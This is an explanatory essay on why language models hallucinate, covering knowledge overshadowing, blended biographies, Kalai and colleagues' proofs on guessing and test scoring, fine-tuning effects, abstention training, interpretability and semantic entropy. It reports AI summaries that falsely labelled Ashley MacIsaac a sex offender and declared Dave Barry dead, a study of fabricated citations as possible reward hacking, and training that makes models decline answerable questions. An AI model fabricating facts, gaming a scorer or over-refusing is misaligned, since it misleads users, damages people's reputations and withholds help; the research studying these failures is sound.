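If a user asks for famous female AI scientists and gets much the same list as for AI scientists in general, the occupation has overshadowed the gender. Hu and colleagues assume nearly the same thing in their proof, that the rest of the prompt has no effect on the choice.

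*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a test on OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, so the frequencies can be counted. When asked for famous people who met two conditions, the model met the more general condition and ignored the other, which usually had a more common alternative in the training text. For example, the text mentions white AI scientists more often than black ones. This is more direct evidence for the role of frequency than Scientist QA provides, but it comes from one small model, and a correlation with word counts does not show that the counts caused the errors.

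A model can also ignore the word "not". Hu and colleagues give the example of asking which physicist did not formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Einstein as the options. A model may wrongly choose Einstein because he is so closely associated with special relativity.

The 2024 paper proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. The method first checks the prompt for a dominant condition, then lowers the scores of answers that this condition alone would favour.

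### Two people in one biography

Models can also combine facts about different people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and showed that models asked for a biography can mix details from several of those entries. Each sentence may be true of somebody, so a fact-checker who takes the sentences one at a time could approve them all, even though the biography as a whole describes no real person.

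In December 2025, a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online, wrongly, that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. Google's AI-generated search summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac told reporters that Google had apologised (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). He sued the company for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the case on 29 July, as Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

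PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* describes an AI summary that correctly mentioned the humorist's Pulitzer Prize but confused him with a political activist of the same name who had died. When Barry reported the error, Google's system at first removed accurate details of his career and kept the claim that he was dead.

Both cases show blending, but neither is a clear example of a common association displacing a rarer one. The false claims about MacIsaac came from online articles about the other man, so the system probably retrieved those articles and linked them to the wrong person. MacIsaac is also likely to be much better known than the other man.

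### Competition and rarity

A model may also be wrong because a fact was too rare in its training text for it to learn. This differs from competition, which depends on how often the fact appears relative to its rivals. In the invented example, the right answer appeared in 100 passages and its rival in 900, so the model gave the rival. If the rival had appeared in only 10, the model would have answered correctly, even though it would have learned the fact no better. Adding passages about a rare fact should help a model learn it, but may not change the answer if a rival is still far more common.

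Asking for the deciding fact on its own, as the probes do, helps to tell whether a model lacks the fact or knows it but is misled by a common association. Both problems seem to contribute to the errors in Scientist QA. Claude at low thinking got 40% of the questions wrong when it missed at least one probe, about twice its error rate when it passed both. All the models also did better when at least one of the two scientists ranked in the top 1% for fame, which suggests that thin knowledge plays a part.

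Rarity matters much less in questions about common sense. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are physically or practically impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests also included numbers that suggest a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so in less than 30% of cases, and models failed more often when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a strong model fail, so the failure rates are far higher than a user would normally see.

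Wu and colleagues then returned to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped anyway. When asked about the underlying fact alone, the models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have the common sense but fail to apply it. That seems right for these cases, where the models had already shown that they saw the problem, but the experiment does not cover the many other cases where they never mentioned it.

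### What reasoning before the answer changes

In Scientist QA, more thinking cut Claude's error rate from 24% to 6%, and DeepSeek's reasoning version made less than a third as many errors as its chat version. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini's errors rose from 73 to 92. A model that writes "Einstein won the Nobel Prize" before choosing has the deciding fact in its context. This probably explains the large gains, but not why GPT-5.2 gained so little.

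The structure of a model's reasoning seems to affect whether it answers the car-wash question correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all 20 attempts with no special instructions. It succeeded in 85% of attempts when told to set out the situation, task, action and result, which made it state the goal before recommending anything. When it was instead told about the car and where it was parked, it succeeded in only 30%.

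The benefit can vanish in a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when the framework was its only instruction. The same framework was also tested inside two long prompts of the kind used in commercial products, and the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

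Both studies used a single question to which the answer is always "drive", so the instructions may only have made the models more likely to say "drive". Wu and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. An instruction to check first whether a task is feasible helped both models they tried it on, but every task in their collection was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored well.

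Li and colleagues' pairs avoid this problem, and such instructions helped very little on them. The researchers tried three instructions, including "think step by step", on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations brought a reliable improvement, of about 4 percentage points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 much worse. The model applied a requirement that wasn't there 31 percentage points more often. DeepSeek R1 reasons before it answers even without being told to, so for that model at least, the experiment tested the extra instruction and not reasoning itself.

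## Why training teaches models to guess

Competing associations can explain why a model picks one answer over another, but not why it answers when it lacks the information, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that invents some facts, because predicting the training text well requires it. They argue that post-training then fails to stop this, because most of the tests developers want their models to do well on give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

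### Generating statements and judging them

In the first step of their proof, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. In the judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, a classifier labels one statement at a time as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are random plausible falsehoods. For example, "There is 1 N in PIANO" is valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is invalid.

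Any language model can double as a classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. For any language model,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, err_iiv is the share of statements it gets wrong in the judging task, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often things happen. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements it accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text.

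The proof has two cases. In the first, the model accepts a falsehood, which means giving it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. In the second, the model rejects true statements that make up, say, 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its output must also be statements it rejects. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of that 10% is false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the judging task.

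A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges whether a reply is valid 10% of the time will therefore answer falsely at least 19.5% of the time. If it misjudges half the time, as it would by guessing at random, that minimum rises to 99.5%.

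A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes errors, and neither does one that only repeats documents from an error-free training text. The bound doesn't rule out such models because they predict new text badly, which makes δ large. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the statements that a model accepts have too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the training penalty, so training will usually make the correction. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

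The proof does not depend on the transformer design or on predicting one word at a time. It covers any kind of mistake, including those of a model that is too limited for its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", which does not indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about men and women are equally common, the model must get at least half of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues put the failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK in the same category.

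The bound alone predicts little, because nobody knows how often a large model would fail the judging task for facts in general. For one class of facts, though, a count from the training text can substitute for that failure rate.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, such as sums, from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. A model can work out only the systematic ones from rules.

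Researchers estimate how many facts, such as birthdays, a model has missed by using a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample leaves out. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 times, and 20 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The next birthday statement someone writes then has roughly a 20% chance of being about a person whose birthday wasn't in the training text. A model that imitates the text will give a date for these people too, because writers usually state a birthday and rarely say they don't know it. The model has no basis for choosing the date, so it will nearly always be wrong. In this example, a model with only pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

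The model may have memorised the birthdays of those 20 people, so its errors may be about other people. The number of facts that appear once in the training data is used to estimate how many others never appeared.

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

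The singleton rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If this rate is 20% and each question has 364 wrong answers, as with birthdays, a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million examples is guaranteed to have an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can be close to the singleton rate, so no general proof could show that errors must be much more common than that.

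Kalai and Vempala's original theorem assumes a calibrated model that writes without a prompt. It also assumes that the training documents are independent, contain no errors and state at most one arbitrary fact each. Plausible falsehoods must far outnumber facts, and unseen statements must on average be equally likely to be true. Most of these conditions make the task easier than real pretraining, so real error rates could well be higher. The last condition is restrictive, because the simplest bound holds only if the unseen facts are fairly similar in probability. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this similarity, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

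The prediction has some experimental support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied how many facts appeared only once in the training data. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), hallucination in these simulations followed novelty as the theorem predicts. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by making a model miscalibrated, so that it put more of its probability on facts it had learned well. This also fits the theorem, because the bound falls as δ rises.

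The theorem does not explain every invented fact equally well, however. Kalai and Vempala argue that pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent references to publications, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Kalai's dissertation probably appears in several places too. The theorem explains the three wrong birthdays better than the three wrong titles, which may come from a failure of recall or from the model's limited capacity to store facts.

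It also explains little about why models join facts wrongly. The singleton result treats the right answers to different questions as independent, but the answers to related questions are not. Anyone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can work out who her son is, and anyone who knows Russ's spouse and the spouse's birthplace can answer the two-hop question about Russ. In Kalai and Vempala's terms, these answers are systematic once the underlying facts are known, so there is no statistical reason to get them wrong. The more general bound covers such errors, but it shows only that the model is bad at recognizing them. The errors arise from how the network stores and retrieves what it has learned.

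### Tests on which guessing always pays

The second step of the argument is that, after pretraining, tests can reward models for guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing is therefore the better choice however small p is, even for a birthday, where p is 1 in 365.

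Most tests give a model no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale of 1 to 10, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the tests also use a language model to mark answers, and it may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct.

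OpenAI illustrates the problem with the results of two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much guessing adds to a score, but it shows how little we can learn about a model's errors from its accuracy score.

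Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored, including tests of programming such as SWE-bench. They do not think that new tests of hallucination will solve the problem, because a model that does well on one of those may still fall behind on all the others. Web search does not remove the problem either, because the main tests still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

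### A penalty that makes caution pay

Under their proposal, each question states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t. Answering therefore scores higher than "I don't know" only when p is greater than t.

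The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points if t is 0.75, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 points if t is 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for t = 0.75, apparently by mistake, since that penalty would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.) The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
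| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer in the second case and decline in the third.

Some exams already penalise wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in the past, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the threshold in the question. If a test hides its penalty, developers have to build a model for one level of caution, and they will disagree about which level is fair. If the test states the penalty, the same model could do best at every threshold by answering more or less often, an ability that Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. In a talk in May 2026, Vempala called such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

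Penalizing wrong answers can also favor a model that never answers. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the SimpleQA results above would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, so the more cautious model would now score higher. But a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the models about a penalty. Still, anyone who uses this scoring would also need to report the number of right answers.

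### Does post-training really encourage invention?

Vempala has called the work "entirely theoretical". The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but it does not show that chatbots guess for this reason. Developers do not usually train a model directly on the public tests, and people's preferences between answers also shape its behaviour.

Naboulsi (2026) tried to test the role of incentives directly in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* "Reward hacking" means scoring better on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in models with only pretraining to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations made post-trained models invent far more of them, but did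 not have that effect on the three pretrained models in the main comparison. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A separate comparison with requests for a longer answer suggested that asking for citations itself mattered.

Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated citations only on surface features, without checking whether the works existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations, and a careless human marker might do the same.

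However, the study also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and this did not happen. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply citations simply because someone asked for them. An AI judge checked the citations using web searches, but the searches worked poorly for part of the study, so some real works may have been counted as fabricated. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes too.

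### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Post-training could encourage models to invent facts in a different way. Some of its worked examples contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, so the model practices stating things it has no basis for. Several researchers suspected that this teaches models to make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained. To find out which facts the model had already learned, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if all 170 were wrong. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets with different proportions of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

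The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when performance was usually at its best, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and they had done considerable harm. In a version fine-tuned only on unknown facts, accuracy on the test facts the original model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. A version fine-tuned on facts the model had sometimes got right still scored 97.5% at that point.

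Gekhman and colleagues found that a straight line described the effect fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. If U rises by 0.1, the model's accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points.

Later work found the same effect but casts doubt on the explanation for it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with smaller open models. When half of the training facts were new, accuracy on other facts the models already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak of 93%. When all the training facts were familiar, accuracy stayed level.

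They then taught a model new facts about two sets of invented things. One set had realistic names, such as Bergadena, supposedly a city in Greece. The other had random codes for names. The realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while the codes did almost none, even with a million new facts. After learning about Bergadena, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If fine-tuning taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, both sets should have done similar harm. The main cause therefore seems to be that new facts disturb old ones about similar things, much like the entanglement Wang and Sun describe in their work on the reversal curse.

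This doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research on such questions, which found that models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. If those examples contain confident answers, we would expect the models to guess confidently.

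Most of the damage to known facts is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model before it learned the new facts, then penalised the model when its predictions drifted from the copy's. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Changing only the attention weights also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. On a more ordinary set of instructions, the penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7, with no drop in the quality of the answers.

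### Training a model to decline

Warning existing models that wrong answers will be penalized does not seem to be enough to stop them from guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned leading models of severe penalties for wrong answers on tests of mathematics, medicine and science, but the models almost never declined to answer. Newer models may respond better, but the result suggests that Kalai and colleagues' scoring has to be part of training as well as the test instructions.

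Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and software rewards the right answers, usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing in the same way as the tests do. Mohamadi and colleagues changed the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for an error. This is the same rule as before with λ = t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence when λ is 1 and above 90% when λ is 9.

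In experiments on logic puzzles, training with low penalties for wrong answers produced models that answered aggressively, while high penalties produced models that often declined. Each model did best at the level of risk that matched its training penalty. That is useful, but less so than a single model that adapts to whatever threshold the user states, because developers would have to choose a level of caution in advance or maintain several models.

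Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can have the same effect as punishing errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and declining scores r, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and sets of questions, the size of the reward for declining directly controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

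Such training can go too far, leading a model to decline questions it could answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the software compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the ones that score above average. If the model declines every time, all its attempts score the same and there is nothing to reinforce, so it may never relearn to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes this kind of collapse as a specific danger of penalising errors, and adds that declining can disable the term that normally keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour.

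A total hallucination rate would hide this kind of failure, because a model that has stopped answering makes no errors. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) therefore splits test questions into those the model answered correctly before training and those it got wrong. Good training should make the model keep answering the first group and decline the second.

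### What caution costs

Kalai and colleagues dispute the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents their view alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answers and the true ones. Under that definition, a model that avoids false statements by replying "I don't know" would presumably still hallucinate wherever a true answer exists.

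How many questions a model has to leave unanswered depends on how well it can separate good guesses from bad ones. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 70% chance on each of another 30, and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 30, and it can tell which are which.

| The model answers when its confidence is | Right | Wrong | Declined |
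|---|---|---|---|
| At any level | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Above 50% | 59 | 11 | 30 |
| Above 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Moving from the first row to the second removes 27 errors and loses only three right answers. Moving to the third removes another nine errors but loses 21 right answers. A modest amount of caution therefore sacrifices few right answers, but near-perfect reliability can require giving up many. A real model would do worse, because it cannot perfectly estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

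Many users may not accept a chatbot that declines to answer. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. He calls 30% a conservative estimate based on Kalai and colleagues' analysis, but their 20% figure for birthdays is hypothetical and concerns obscure facts that few people ask about. Everyday requests, such as help with an email, would seldom call for a refusal.

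A cautious chatbot can also do better than refuse to answer, by leaving out a doubtful detail, asking what the user meant or giving a less precise answer. If it knew only that Kalai's birthday was in autumn, it could say so. Right-or-wrong marking usually gives such replies no credit, although many users would find them helpful.

The more serious part of Xing's objection is that new scoring rules could change which models top the rankings without changing which ones people pay for. A doctor or lawyer may well prefer a chatbot that often declines to answer, and a stated threshold would let one product serve both them and casual users. But casual users notice every refusal and notice a wrong answer only after checking it, so a company that makes its chatbot more cautious may lose customers to one whose chatbot guesses.

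## What a model can tell about its own knowledge and reasoning

To decline to answer only when it should, a chatbot needs some way to separate what it knows from what it would have to invent. Researchers have found signals in models that help with this. These signals work fairly well when a model has learned nothing about a name, but poorly for mistakes it makes every time.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

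Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, also studied what makes the model answer or decline a question. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about anyone called Michael Batkin, but a sport nearly always follows "plays the sport of". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

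In a conversation with a user, the model declines to answer unless something in the question looks familiar. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they seem to switch on by default whenever a name appears. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

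This goes wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined. The familiar-name features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they helped suppress the "can't answer" features.

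Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by strengthening or suppressing features by hand:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen familiar-name and known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen familiar-name and known-answer features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress familiar-name and known-answer features | Eventually declines |
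| Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Does not decline |

The last result doesn't fit the account. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism. But other researchers had already found features for known and unknown names that affect whether a model answers. These features were found in a model with only pretraining and also influenced its chat version, which suggests that post-training uses a signal that was already there.

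The chatbots that invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may have failed in the same way, since Kalai is well known in the field, but nobody has traced how they produced those answers.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Made-up concepts are a convenient way to test whether a model can detect gaps in its knowledge, because any details it gives about them are invented. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 such concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and built event names such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

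They then asked 23 models about these concepts, using the full set for six models and smaller sets for the rest. A reply counted as a hallucination if it gave information without expressing enough doubt. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies. In a check on 120 of them, it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Among the six models, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The rates also depended heavily on the question, as these results for about 1,000 made-up terms show:

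| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely claimed that made-up terms existed, but it gave meanings for 42% of them. It must often have had some signal that a term was unfamiliar and answered anyway because asking what a term means implies that it exists.

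Larger models were not reliably better. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model explained 51% of the made-up terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about half as often as the original on medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of questions about legal terms, compared with 64% for the original.

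A model can also decline to answer and still invent false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that counted as declining and found false information in 11 of them. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, correctly doubted the "Delta Air train crash", but then made up a story about a plane grounded by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

To check whether the results for made-up concepts extend to real ones, Jung and Gonen compared them with results for rare concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the rate at which models declined to answer about made-up concepts correlated strongly with the rate for rare concepts (0.78) and weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). Models also declined in similar ways for rare and made-up concepts, for example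 by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a misspelling.

That makes the test a reasonable guide to which models are likely to be careless about obscure subjects. It does not show that they invent facts about rare concepts at the rates in the table, because Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer, not how often their answers were right. Some of the models that declined most also declined more often on common concepts, so a low hallucination rate partly reflects a general tendency to decline. Some of the made-up terms are also easy to interpret. "Levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a real skin condition, and a model that explains it as a rash caused by the drug has made a sensible guess, even if it should have said that it was guessing.

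### Asking a model how sure it is

A chatbot would be more useful if it could attach a degree of confidence to each answer. This requires good calibration, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

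Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its confidence is off by 15 points in the first group and by none in the second, so the average calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it gave the answer's tokens. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, comparing each pretrained model with its assistant version on about 22,000 trivia questions. The calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.10 for the pretrained models and between 0.26 and 0.40 for the assistants. Each pretrained model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while each assistant gave 560 to 2,061. These errors were most common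 for fairly obscure subjects.

Some of the increase came from the chat format, but when Huang and colleagues gave three of the assistants the same plain prompts as the pretrained models, the assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The exact figures are uncertain, since the count for one Qwen assistant was 1,768 in one experiment and 924 in another, but confident errors increased in every model, which agrees with OpenAI's earlier measurements on GPT-4. A training method that limits how strongly a model can favor the preferred answer over the alternatives reduced confident errors by up to 35% in one model, compared with the standard method.

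Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. In a method called P(True), the program shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether one of them is true or false, and takes the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence. A user would more likely ask the chatbot how sure it is, or rely on how sure it sounds. But *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) attributes overconfident hallucinations to a mismatch between the uncertainty a model expresses in words and the uncertainty that shows in its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday illustrate the mismatch.

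### Comparing several answers

Those three dates suggest a better test, which is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simply comparing the words doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem in three steps. They collected ten answers to each question. They then used another model to group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other. Finally, they calculated how spread out the answers were across the groups:

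semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. In the simplest version, this is just the share of answers in that group. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they scatter. Here is how this might look for the question of where Marie Curie was born, with invented answers:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
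| Warsaw 10 times | 0 |
| Warsaw 6 times, Paris 3 times, Kraków once | 0.90 |
| Paris 10 times | 0 |

The second row's score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. DeepSeek's three different birthdays would score ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about trivia, biology, mathematics and other subjects, using chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer was scored as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a version of entropy that ignored meaning. Variation in the meaning of a model's answers was therefore a better guide to its errors than its own assessment of whether an answer was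 true.

The method can also check longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the grouping can fail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

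Farquhar and colleagues look for "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change for no good reason. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite way, since under their definition a model that sometimes gets this question right is not confabulating.

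### When every answer is wrong in the same way

The last row of the Curie table shows the main weakness of semantic entropy. Ten identical wrong answers score zero, just like ten identical right ones. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same point with five matching wrong answers, and notes that language models are very prone to repeating an error. In a real case, Qwen2.5 gave 21 identical wrong answers about the definition of "unilateralism".

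Models often give the same wrong answer each time they are asked. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all have the same wrong meaning. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, asking again will fail to reveal a growing share of the remaining errors.

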